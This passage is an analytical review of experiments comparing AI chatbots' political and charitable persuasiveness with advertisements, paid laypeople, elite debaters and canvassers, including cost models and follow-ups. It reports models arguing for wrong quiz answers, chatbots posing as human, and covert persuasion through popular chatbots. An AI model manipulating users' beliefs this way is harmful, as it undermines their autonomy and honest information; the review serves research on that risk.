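The paper concludes that modern language models outperform standard campaign advertisements. Its direct evidence comes from comparing four models from mid-2025 with one advertisement on one issue. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, the conclusion is inferred from those results. The inference is plausible, since newer models from the same companies are unlikely to be much worse at persuasion, but the size of their advantage over an advertisement is unknown.

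### A short video against a long chat

Participants in the August comparison spent much more time with the AI than with the advertisement. The advertisement lasted 43 seconds, while participants could chat for up to 500 seconds. Reading the chatbot's 614 words takes about three minutes at 200 words a minute, and participants also typed a median of 68 words. A speaker at 150 words a minute says about 110 words in 43 seconds. The chatbots' 6.8-point lead is therefore the combined effect of more time, more argument and the ability to respond.

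The advertisement was more persuasive per minute. It moved opinion by 13.5 points in well under a minute, while the chatbots took at least three minutes to move it by 20.3. Later advertisements would probably add less than the first, so five in a row shouldn't be expected to move opinion by 67 points.

Some evidence suggests that a longer video would not have closed the gap. On the tuition question, the three-minute recording of the teacher raised support by 15.7 points in December 2024, and the chatbot in that experiment raised it by 15.5. The 43-second advertisement in March also came within about a point of its chatbot. The December video was four times as long but did no better relative to the AI. However, the two videos had different speakers and arguments, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length.

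The number of words doesn't explain the differences between models either. In August, Claude and Grok wrote medians of 644 and 648 words, but Claude was the most persuasive model on tuition and Grok the least. Length could still account for part of the difference between chatbots and advertisements.

To test whether replying to people makes each minute with a chatbot more persuasive, a study should include a comparison group that spends the same amount of time with material that doesn't reply, such as a longer film or several advertisements on the same issue. The 2025 and 2026 papers have no such group.

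Comparing AI conversations with advertisements as campaigns normally run them is the better way to find out what AI adds to a campaign's existing tools. Campaigns buy 30-second advertisements because few people would watch an eight-minute one. If a chatbot can hold someone's attention for eight minutes, that ability is part of its advantage, and a comparison that cut the chat to 43 seconds would leave it out. But the experiments paid their participants, so they don't show that a chatbot can hold people's attention that long outside a paid study. The cost estimates in the 2025 paper are meant to account for the difficulty of getting people to chat.

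Campaigns usually advertise to the same person repeatedly. Acronym's 2020 campaign, for example, showed people hundreds of advertisements. A realistic comparison would test several weeks of repeated advertising against the number of chats a voter would really have, and measure opinion at the end. Comparing one chat with one advertisement is easier, but it doesn't match the time people spend on each or reflect how campaigns advertise.

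The choice of advertisement may matter as much as its length. Each of these experiments used one video per issue, so a weak or unusually strong video could decide the result. A stronger test of newer models would use a dozen or more advertisements on each issue and compare the chatbots with both the average advertisement and the best one, since a campaign would use the best.

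## AI conversations compared with live human persuaders

An AI may persuade people better than an advertisement does only because it can converse and answer questions. Comparing it with a person typing in the same chat window controls for this, since both can converse. Researchers have compared AI with survey participants, champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and in the largest set of experiments the AI was more persuasive than all of them. Its lead over ordinary people was twice its lead over the best-prepared debaters, and those debaters were as persuasive as the AI when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human.

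### A debate and a quiz

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents, both human and AI, received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and party.

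When GPT-4 had these facts, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two humans who lacked them (interval 26% to 161%). When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were 22% higher, which could be due to chance (−16% to 77%). The paper also converts the 81% result into a probability, reporting that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. That figure follows from the odds (1.812 ÷ 2.812) but leaves out cases in which the human and the AI were equally persuasive.

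The paper originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal facts than without them. In an *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) raised the p-value for that difference from 0.04 to 0.07, so the experiment doesn't establish that personalization helped.

The debate tested neither side at its best. The humans received €2.50 however well they argued, had three or four minutes for each stage, and often defended a position they didn't hold. GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage, so the humans wrote more. Salvi and colleagues recommend that future work include experts such as competitive debaters or political campaigners.

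The debate experiment also lacked a control condition without persuasion. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal facts, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. GPT-4's advantage over human opponents therefore doesn't show how far either would move someone who was only listening.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders. (Other papers cite this study under an earlier lead author, Philipp Schoenegger.) Participants earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. A human or Claude argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders had a reason to try, because they earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

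Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. On these figures Claude seems only 1.13 times as persuasive, but people would often have picked the assigned answer anyway. A group that took the quiz alone provides a better baseline:

| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer | Average shift from the solo group's 70.2% |
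| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 13.7 points |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 7.8 points |

Measured this way, Claude was about 1.75 times as persuasive as the humans. Its lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question, while the humans' persuasiveness held steady. Testing a single conversation may therefore overstate an AI's lead over a human across repeated conversations, at least where people can catch the AI arguing for something false.

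A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not significantly outperform the human persuaders overall. Liu and colleagues compared it with the humans from the earlier experiment, so the result has the weaknesses of any reused baseline.

### Five groups of human persuaders

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. Four preregistered studies, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations in which an AI or a human tried to persuade one of 6,923 people. The first three studies measured opinions on ten British policy issues, and the fourth measured donations.

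In the first three studies, participants from Prolific rated their agreement with a policy position on three 0–100 scales, chatted by text, and then rated their agreement again. The software randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, a persuasive AI, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes, and participants could leave after the second turn.

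The table gives each human group's effect, in points, relative to the neutral chat. For the three groups in Study 1, the AI's lead is its effect in that study (about 12.9 points) minus the human group's effect.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Human effect | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | Recruited on Prolific | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Won a four-round online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.7 |
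| Elite debaters | World championship debaters with about five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | Used a coaching tool after Study 1 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | Median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The experts could research the issues in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000. The 19 canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at important moments.

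The AI's exact leads depend on the analysis. Its lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points instead of 4.6 when the researchers fitted one statistical model to the first two studies together.

The choice of human comparator strongly affects the headline result. In Study 1, the AI's effect of 12.9 points is 2.7 times that of random laypeople and 1.6 times that of elite debaters, with the same AI conversations used in both comparisons. An evaluation that had recruited only laypeople could have reported that the AI was nearly three times as persuasive as humans.

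Unlike the leads, the ratios also depend on the neutral chat. If a blank-page control had made every persuasive effect in Study 1 look 2 points larger, the AI's effect would be 14.9 points and the debaters' 10.3, and the ratio would fall from 1.6 to 1.4. The AI would still lead by 4.6 points, because subtracting one effect from the other cancels whatever they share. A lead in points is therefore the safer way to compare an AI with humans, but the neutral chat is still needed to measure how much either persuades.

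Differences in dropout between groups don't explain the AI's lead over human persuaders. Between 4% and 5% of matched participants in the first three studies gave no final opinion, and in Studies 1 and 2 fewer people dropped out of the AI and control groups than out of the human persuader groups. The AI still led when the researchers recalculated the results under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out.

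### How good were the humans?

Better selection and preparation doubled the human persuaders' effect, from 4.7 points for random laypeople to 9.7 for coached debaters. We can't tell how much of the increase came from talent, practice or money, because the groups differed in all three. A study could test motivation more cleanly by offering large bonuses to a random half of the persuaders in one group.

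The AI also had help that the humans lacked. It was instructed to rely on information, the most effective strategy for changing attitudes in earlier experiments. The debaters had about an hour and a half of practice conversations, without feedback on how persuasive they had been. Tournament winners learned only whether they had advanced to the next round. Human persuaders first received feedback in Study 2, through the coaching tool.

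Advice to use more facts might not have helped the human persuaders much. In 71% of human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were about as persuasive as the human conversations that relied on facts, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points (4.4 to 7.6). Since persuaders chose and reported their own strategies, this isn't an experimental test of stories against facts.

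The paper reports that no individual human was more persuasive than the AI. Each person held too few conversations for a precise score (the elite debaters averaged about 18), so the researchers modeled how much persuaders differ within each group. They detected no differences among the elite debaters, so they instead used a standard deviation of 0.7 points estimated from all the groups. On that assumption, a coached debater two standard deviations above the average would have an effect of 11.1 points (9.7 + 2 × 0.7), below the AI's 13.9 in the combined analysis.

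Failing to detect differences between debaters doesn't show that they were equally good. To find out whether the best human can match an AI, researchers would need hundreds of conversations from each of a few top performers. They would also need to pick those performers using one set of conversations and score them on another, because the top scorer in a small sample has usually benefited from luck as well as skill.

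Other professions might do better than the groups tested. Hackenburg and colleagues mention experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians. The studies support the claim that these AI models beat the tested groups in text chat, and those groups were strong enough to rule out lack of effort as the explanation.

### Slowing the AI down

The unconstrained AI replied in under a second, with messages averaging 294 words. Elite debaters took 95 seconds to reply, and their messages averaged 54 words.

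Study 2 included a version of the AI with caps on speed and length, set to match the debaters in Study 1. The researchers delayed its replies by an average of 92 seconds. Length was harder to control because the models didn't reliably follow instructions about word counts, so the researchers adjusted the target every day:

new target = (debaters' average − share collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

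The debaters averaged 51 words by the measure used here. If the AI had averaged 60 words after 40% of the conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words, to bring the overall average down to 51. The method equalizes average length, so individual messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's. In the end, the constrained AI averaged 55 words.

| Persuader in Study 2 | Words per message | Delay | Effect compared with the unconstrained AI |
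| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | Under 1 second | — |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |

The constrained AI and the coached debaters were about equally persuasive. The AI's whole advantage over these debaters therefore seems to come from how fast and how much it writes, rather than from its choice of words and arguments. But the constrained AI kept about 70% of the unconstrained AI's effect with messages less than a fifth as long, so most of its persuasiveness didn't depend on the extra volume.

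The constrained AI was both slower and briefer, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more. The delays may account for some of the drop in persuasion, because waiting a minute and a half for a short reply is dull, and participants rated their enjoyment 6.4 points lower with the constrained AI. Testing a fast AI with short replies and a slow AI with long ones would separate the two effects.

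### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think volume makes the AI more persuasive by letting it make more factual claims. An automated system counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation for the unconstrained AI and 12 for the constrained one. Consistent with this, participants rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. They also felt 7 points less understood by the constrained AI, but found it more human-like.

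Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The pattern held among the human groups alone. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, the difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer statistically significant.

This part of the evidence is weaker than the experiment with the constrained AI, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. An interested participant may keep a conversation going, which produces more claims, and may also be easier to persuade. The 13 groups also differed in many other ways, including skill and preparation. If more claims do persuade people better, the data don't show whether this is because each claim adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to contain an argument that suits the reader, or because people take a long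 list as a sign of a strong case.

Wording may also explain some of Claude's lead in the quiz experiment. Liu and colleagues found that part of the lead was statistically associated with words of extreme certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". In the 2026 experiments, however, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and was still more persuasive. Claude's quiz messages were about five times as long as the humans' (70 words per question compared with 14), so length could have contributed to both results.

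In a separate experiment in Walter (2026), *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, 847 Americans with a view on cutting immigration talked to GPT-4o, talked to another participant, or read a text. The aim was to move them towards the middle of a seven-point scale. The AI and the human persuaders had a list of the arguments in the text, and the humans could earn a $1 bonus. Each format reduced the average distance from the middle by roughly 10%, with no significant differences between them.

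This fits the idea that content matters more than who delivers it. But with about 280 people per format, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the humans were free to ignore the list. Also, people who are already close to the middle can't move much further toward it, so one persuader has less room to beat another than on a scale where opinion can keep moving in the same direction.

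### Should researchers equalize speed and length?

An evaluator can compare the debaters with the unconstrained AI, which is 4 points ahead of them, or with the constrained version, which ties with them. The constrained version is a fairer test of whether AI is better at choosing arguments. The unconstrained version is more informative for forecasting what happens when a campaign replaces its online volunteers with AI, because a deployed AI would keep its speed.

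A deployed AI may still face limits on length, because people may not read 294 words in a text message or a social media reply. In those settings, testing an AI limited to short messages is closer to actual use, although the AI would still reply faster than a person. The best design would apply only the limits that the real channel imposes.

The experiment's design caused some of the humans' slowness. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep participants from using AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. They had to write every message from scratch, while a campaign worker who answers the same questions every day can paste in prepared paragraphs. Giving human persuaders a searchable library of approved answers would make the comparison realistic, and might considerably narrow the gap with AI if the number of claims matters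 as much as the researchers think.

Speech would change the comparison even more. A debater who typed 54 words in 95 seconds wrote about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking. Speaking at 150 words a minute, the same person could say them in 22 seconds. An AI can't usefully speak much faster than people can listen, so it would lose most of its advantage in word count. It might keep other advantages, such as a better memory for facts, but we can't tell from the typed experiments how large those would be.

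Researchers could also equalize accuracy. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making false claims. The models' accuracy varied widely, with some more accurate than the human groups and others far less. A human who checks every fact before using it would be at a disadvantage against a model that doesn't. An evaluation could require both sides to be equally accurate, or at least report accuracy alongside persuasion.

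Equalizing also doesn't show which number matters for society. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, recommends always asking "Compared to what?" If an AI replaces a champion debater in a conversation, the change is the AI's lead over the debater, which is 4 or 5 points. If it talks to someone whom no campaign would have contacted, the change is the full 13 points. The second case may be more common, because champion debaters are scarce and AI conversations are cheap.

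### Asking for money

The canvassers may have done poorly on policy issues because the topics were unfamiliar to them, so Study 4 tested canvassers on fundraising. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After a text conversation with a canvasser, a persuasive AI, or the neutral AI, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

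The persuasive AI raised donations by 21.3 pence relative to the neutral chat (16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The AI brought in 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers (11.3 to 18.1). It increased the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points, and donors gave about 13 pence more on average.

The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The estimated ratio is 3.2, but the canvassers' effect is small, and its estimate is imprecise partly because the control group had only 341 people. Applying Fieller's method to the published intervals gives a range for the ratio from about 2 to more than 10. The AI's lead in pence is much better established than the ratio.

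The AI in this comparison was also more carefully selected than the humans. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had done best in the earlier studies, and told it to explain what a donation would achieve, a strategy that had worked in previous research on political action. They compared its results with the average of all 18 professional canvassers. This comparison is reasonable for predicting what a charity would gain by switching to AI, but it doesn't show that AI beats the best fundraisers.

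The result matters because attitudes and behaviour don't always change together. Earlier work had found that information-heavy conversations, which change attitudes most, were less effective at getting people to act. Here the AI also beat the human persuaders at changing behaviour, using a different strategy. But the stakes were very low. AppcoUK's past donors gave an average of about £36 each from their own money, while the participants were dividing a £1 bonus they had just received. People may part with a small windfall much more easily than with their savings, so an AI that is good at getting people to give away part of a bonus may not be good at getting them to donate their savings.

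### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. 2,782 people from the first three studies rated the same issues again, a median of ten months after their conversations. The figures below are for the conversations in this follow-up, in points relative to the neutral chat.

| | Immediately | At follow-up (95% interval) | Share remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
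| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

At follow-up, the AI was still ahead of the humans, but its lead was only about a quarter as large as before. The ratio of the two follow-up effects would make the AI nearly five times as persuasive, but the humans' remaining effect is too close to zero for that ratio to be useful.

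The lasting effect is some evidence that the AI really changed opinions, because participants who were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear would probably not have kept it up for ten months. But this applies only to the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 points could have been real persuasion that wore off, a temporary wish to please, or both.

A larger share of the AI's effect remained at the follow-up, but the estimate of the human effect is so imprecise that the true share remaining could be similar for both. The follow-up therefore doesn't show that AI effects fade more slowly than human ones. The researchers hadn't preregistered it, although they used the same statistical models as before. People who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human returned at similar rates, which makes selective dropout a less likely explanation for the AI's remaining lead.

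There was no lasting difference in donations. When participants in Study 4 received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to canvassers (interval −2.2 to 5.0). Neither group gave detectably more than the control group.

As with canvassing, a fair comparison measures the AI's and the humans' effects after the same delay. For example, the AI's effect after ten months is smaller than the random laypeople's effect immediately after the chat. None of these studies tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

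### What a typed chat leaves out

The canvassers had learned their trade in person, and in typed chat they did no better than laypeople who had won a typing-based tournament, so the experiments may not have measured their full ability. The results show what would happen if a fundraising firm moved its staff to online chat, but not that an AI would beat the same staff in person.

Hackenburg and colleagues point to studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and attentive listening did not increase persuasion. These findings make it less likely that human persuaders would be much more effective face to face, but they don't rule it out. People who speak don't have to type, and the experiment with the constrained AI suggests that writing speed was the main obstacle for human persuaders. A voice study with human and AI callers would test this directly.

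All the conversations were between strangers. Much political persuasion by text happens between friends or relatives, and the researchers note that existing relationships can make such messages unusually effective. An AI that is more persuasive than a stranger might therefore be less persuasive than a friend or relative. A campaign that asks its supporters to message their friends needs a different human baseline from one that hires debaters.

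The participants had agreed to take part and earned about £12 an hour. Many completed several sessions, but the AI's lead also appeared in people's first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. Payment may have helped the AI more than the humans, because a paid participant will read a 294-word message from the AI that an unpaid person might skip, while a debater's 54 words are easy to read either way.

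## Adjusting for reach and attention

Comparisons with forced exposure leave out the cost of getting people to listen. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried to include it, and estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 per voter persuaded with a chatbot and $100 per voter persuaded with video advertising. The chatbot is cheaper only because they assume that advertisements lose 99% of their survey effect in real use and that chatbots lose none.

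### The cost model

The model combines the price of reaching someone with the effect on that person:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ (survey effect × discount factor)

In the December 2024 experiment, the chatbot and the teacher's video each still had a survey effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks.

For advertising, the model uses non-skippable YouTube ads that run before a video. Campaign practitioners told the researchers that these cost about $50 per 1,000 views during the 2024 election, or $0.05 per view. With a discount factor of 1%, the cost per persuaded voter is $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100.

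A chatbot conversation cost $2.39 with participants from Prolific, and $2.64 or $3.68 with people recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. With no discount, the cheapest gives $2.39 ÷ 0.05 = $48 and the most expensive $3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $74. The version since published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* puts the range at $48 to $75 and leaves the $100 unchanged, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

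The paper calls these costs per vote, but the experiment measured opinions about college benefits for undocumented immigrants. A person who changes their mind about those benefits may not change their vote.

The paper's text describes the 5 points as the effect on support for in-state tuition, but its detailed results show an effect of 7 points for both methods. The average across all three policy questions was about 5. Using 7 points would lower the costs to $34 to $53 for the chatbot and $71 for the advertisement. The chatbot would still be cheaper, because both costs fall by the same proportion.

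### Where the 1% comes from

Chen and colleagues asked 17 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate the discount factor for advertisements, and 12 replied. The question described a video that had moved opinion on an immigration policy by 16 points immediately after people watched it in a survey. The experts estimated how much of that effect would remain one day after people saw the video as a non-skippable YouTube advertisement. Their median estimate was 14%, or about 2.2 points, with a range from 1% to 60%.

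The model uses the lowest answer. Chen and colleagues defend this choice by citing the near-zero effects in field experiments and evidence that experts overestimate how well they can judge persuasion. But the near-zero average comes from votes for candidates in general elections. Kalla and Broockman's average for ballot measures, which are closer to a tuition policy, is about 65 times the 0.05 points that a 1% discount factor implies. That average comes from few studies, but it suggests that 1% is too low for opinions on policy.

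Chen and colleagues did not ask the experts about the chatbot. They assumed a discount factor of 100% for it, which they acknowledge may overstate what a chatbot would achieve.

They call the 1% conservative, which is true for their conclusion that chatbots don't currently pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods. Even assumptions this favourable to the chatbot make it at most about twice as cost-effective. The same assumptions are generous, though, for the claim that chatbots are cheaper. Simon cites the cost estimates as a sign that AI has made persuasion very cheap, at least in theory, but those estimates can support that claim only if the 1% is about right.

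### Changing the discount factor

The costs below come from putting other discount factors into Chen and colleagues' formula and are not their own estimates. With a price of $0.05 and a survey effect of 5 points, the advertisement's cost per persuaded voter is $1 divided by its discount factor.

| Share of the survey effect that remains | Advertisement | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (lowest expert answer) | $100 | $4,780 to $7,360 |
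| 14% (median) | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 60% (highest) | $1.70 | $80 to $120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |

The published comparison takes the advertisement's cost from the first row and the chatbot's from the last. A conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as a view, so within any single row the advertisement is cheaper by that factor.

The chatbot would be cheaper only if it kept at least 48 times as large a share of its effect as the advertisement does. If the chatbot kept its whole effect, the advertisement would have to keep less than about 2.1% of its own (against the cheapest conversations) or 1.4% (against the most expensive). If the advertisement keeps the median 14%, the chatbot is more expensive even if it loses none of its effect, because it still costs $48.

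More persuasive models lower the chatbot's cost, but not by enough to change this conclusion. On tuition, the newer chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested in August 2025 were 50% more persuasive than an advertisement. If that advantage lasted as long as the effects themselves, the chatbot's cost would fall to between $32 and $49, and the advertisement would be more expensive only if it kept less than about 2% to 3% of its effect.

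The price of advertising matters as much as the discount factor. Non-skippable advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views according to Google, far below the practitioners' figure of $50. At Google's prices, the advertisement would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if it kept only 1% of its effect. The practitioners' figure is probably more realistic for the weeks before an election, when campaigns bid against each other, but using it favoured the chatbot.

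### Should both methods get the same discount?

There is a good argument for discounting the chatbot less than the advertisement. An advertiser pays for a view even if the viewer is looking at another screen, whereas the cost per conversation already includes the cost of reaching people who ignored the invitation. Someone who types a reply is also giving the conversation at least some attention. In the survey experiments, the researchers told people to watch the video carefully, so part of its measured effect depends on attention that a real advertisement wouldn't get.

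This argument can be put into numbers by splitting the advertisement's discount factor in two:

discount factor = share of viewers who pay attention × share of the effect that remains among them

Suppose that one viewer in four pays attention. An overall factor of 14% then means that the advertisement keeps 56% of its effect among attentive viewers. If the chatbot lost nothing to inattention but otherwise shrank as much as the advertisement, it would also keep 56% of its effect. It would then cost $85 to $131 per persuaded voter, compared with $7 for the advertisement. The difference in attention therefore makes unequal discounts reasonable, but it doesn't make the chatbot cheaper than the advertisement.

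Some causes of shrinkage affect both methods, and paying attention to a chatbot doesn't prevent them. People in a survey may give the answer they think the researcher wants, and outside the survey they later hear the other side's arguments.

People who choose to chat may also respond differently from survey participants. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people from Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta. Someone who clicks on an invitation to discuss immigration may want to defend a firm opinion, or may already agree with the chatbot, so there is no opinion to change.

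The model also assigns the full 5 points to anyone on Meta who wrote one message, whereas the median participant in the survey experiment that produced the 5 points wrote about four messages and 98 words.

A discount factor near 100% is easiest to justify for a campaign run on Prolific, which would be persuading the same kind of people under nearly the same conditions as the experiment. But such a campaign amounts to repeating the survey experiment, so it doesn't show what happens when a chatbot has to compete for attention.

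### Two attempts to recruit people on Meta

Chen and colleagues ran two small advertising campaigns to see how many people would talk to a political chatbot. One campaign offered no payment for a conversation, and the other offered $1.

| | No payment | $1 offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates (2025) | 12–16 February | 17–18 March |
| Spending on advertisements | $199.74 | $96.35 |
| People who saw the advertisement | 14,523 | 8,253 |
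| People who responded | 650 clicked | 248 took the survey |
| Wrote at least one message | 55 | 102 |
| Wrote at least two messages | — | 73 |
| Cost per conversation, including the AI | $3.68 | $2.64 |

More than nine in ten people who clicked on the unpaid advertisement wrote nothing. In the paid trial, 59% of those who took the survey wrote nothing, so they read only an opening line that introduced the topic and asked for their thoughts. In that trial, 168 people gave an email address to claim the $1, so at least 66 of them asked for payment without writing anything.

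Without payment, 0.4% of viewers wrote at least one message, compared with 1.2% with payment. Payment probably helped, but the researchers ran the two campaigns a month apart and didn't randomize the offer. The unpaid trial also had only 55 conversations, so from sampling error alone, the true cost per conversation could be anywhere from about $2.80 to $4.90. The paid trial's figure of $2.64 per conversation includes people who wrote a single message, and counting only those who wrote two raises it to $3.67.

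The AI cost about $0.05 per conversation to run, so nearly all the money went on finding people and, in the paid trial, on gift cards. Cheaper models would barely reduce the total.

The timing of the trials also made the chatbot look cheaper. Its recruiting advertisements on Meta cost about $12 to $14 per 1,000 people in the early months of a year without a national election, while the YouTube price of $50 comes from the 2024 campaign. If recruiting had also cost $50 per 1,000 people, the chatbot would have cost about $115 per persuaded voter in the paid trial and $265 in the unpaid one, both more than the video advertisement's $100. The two prices needn't match, because a short video and an invitation in a social media feed are different products, but a comparison for use in an election should take both prices from an election.

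### How many people a campaign could persuade

A low cost per voter doesn't help a campaign much if it runs out of people to persuade. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States. Chen and colleagues estimate that talking to all of them would produce 5,500 votes, spread across the country.

Meta offers a much larger audience. If half of American adults, about 130 million people, saw the paid advertisement and responded at the same rate as in the trial, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations of at least two messages and 57,000 votes. At the trial's prices, that would cost about $4.2 million. The response rate would probably be lower in practice, because a university ran the trial's advertisements and people tend to respond better to universities than to other sponsors.

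For YouTube, the researchers use an estimated audience of 42 million people in a month. That audience would yield 21,000 votes at the 1% discount factor and 294,000 at 14%.

The intention-to-treat effect, which averages over everyone who saw the invitation, makes the two methods comparable. In the paid Meta trial, 1.2% of viewers wrote at least one message, so a 5-point effect on them is about 0.06 points across all viewers. Counting only those who wrote at least two messages gives 0.044 points. The YouTube advertisement's effect is 0.05 points at the lowest expert discount factor and 0.7 at the median. At the lowest factor, the invitation to chat persuades about as many people per viewer as the video if the chatbot keeps its whole survey effect, but at the median the video persuades more than ten times as many.

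### How people judge AI outreach

The formula also assumes that an invitation has no effect on people who ignore it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, give some reason to doubt this. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about outreach from a campaign on the other side of that issue. The researchers randomly varied whether the conversation would be with a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it was meant to inform or persuade.

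People were about equally willing to talk to an AI or a human. On a seven-point scale, the difference in willingness between AI and human outreach was 0.02 points in the United States (−0.17 to 0.21) and −0.03 in the United Kingdom (−0.21 to 0.14). But they rated AI outreach as less acceptable, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in the United Kingdom, or about 0.4 standard deviations. They also thought worse of the organization behind it, by 0.55 and 0.48 points, and more often said they would avoid the campaign in future.

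Revealing an intention to persuade reduced willingness more than revealing the use of AI. The reduction was 0.23 points in the United Kingdom and 0.18 in the United States, though the US result narrowly missed statistical significance. A campaign that wants conversations therefore has more reason to hide its intention to persuade than its use of AI.

AI may attract some people whom canvassers can't reach. In the United Kingdom, the more people said they avoided political conversations, the better AI did relative to a human on willingness to take part. The American result was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

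Respondents were reacting to a description rather than a real invitation, and stated willingness predicts behaviour poorly. The average rating was 3.6 to 3.8 on the seven-point scale, slightly below the midpoint, but only about 1% of the people who saw the paid Meta advertisement wrote anything. The ratings might also be less negative for a campaign people already support.

The loss of trust could still matter to the cost model because many people see an invitation for each one who accepts it. In the paid Meta trial, 113 people saw the advertisement for every conversation of at least two messages. At 5 points per conversation, the chatbot gains one supporter for about every 2,260 people who see the advertisement. If the invitation turned one person in 2,260 against the campaign's position, it would cancel the gain. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch didn't measure whether AI outreach changes anyone's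 position, so there is no evidence that this happens, but an effect that small would be almost impossible to detect. Video advertisements may annoy people too, and the experiment didn't include them.

Once a conversation has started, the AI label seems to matter little. Hedrih suggests that people may have trusted the chatbot more because they met it in a scientific study, and that scepticism outside the study could weaken its effect. In the December 2024 experiment, however, half of the chatbots claimed to be human, and they were no more persuasive than those that said they were AI (a difference of 0.00 on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033). The experiment did not test the effect of the scientific setting, which was the same for both groups.

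### Attention as part of the capability

The Meta trials support Simon's view that attention is the bottleneck, since the audience cost far more than the AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* raises a related doubt. The most persuasive conversations in the institute's research were long and dense with information, and it is unclear to what extent people would have such conversations voluntarily.

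A persuader can win more attention, though. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts capturing attention and building relationships as persuasive abilities. By that definition, the recruitment trials tested only part of what an AI might do, because the researchers wrote the invitation and bought the space for it, and the chatbot could start persuading only after someone replied. An AI that wrote and tested its own invitations might recruit people more cheaply.

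A company that already runs a popular chatbot would not need to recruit anyone. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and in 2026 they warned that someone who gained control of such a system could use people's reliance on it for mass persuasion. Without recruitment, a conversation costs the $0.05 needed to run the AI, the same as one YouTube view in the model. The chatbot would then be as cost-effective as the advertisement at equal discount factors, and more cost-effective if it kept a larger share of its effect.

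However, people mostly open chatbots for reasons unrelated to politics, so the provider would have to wait for the subject to come up or raise it uninvited. When Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested waiting for the subject to come up, eight weeks of covert argument had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. Free access to an audience therefore doesn't justify a discount factor of 100% either.

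## Field experiments with AI persuaders

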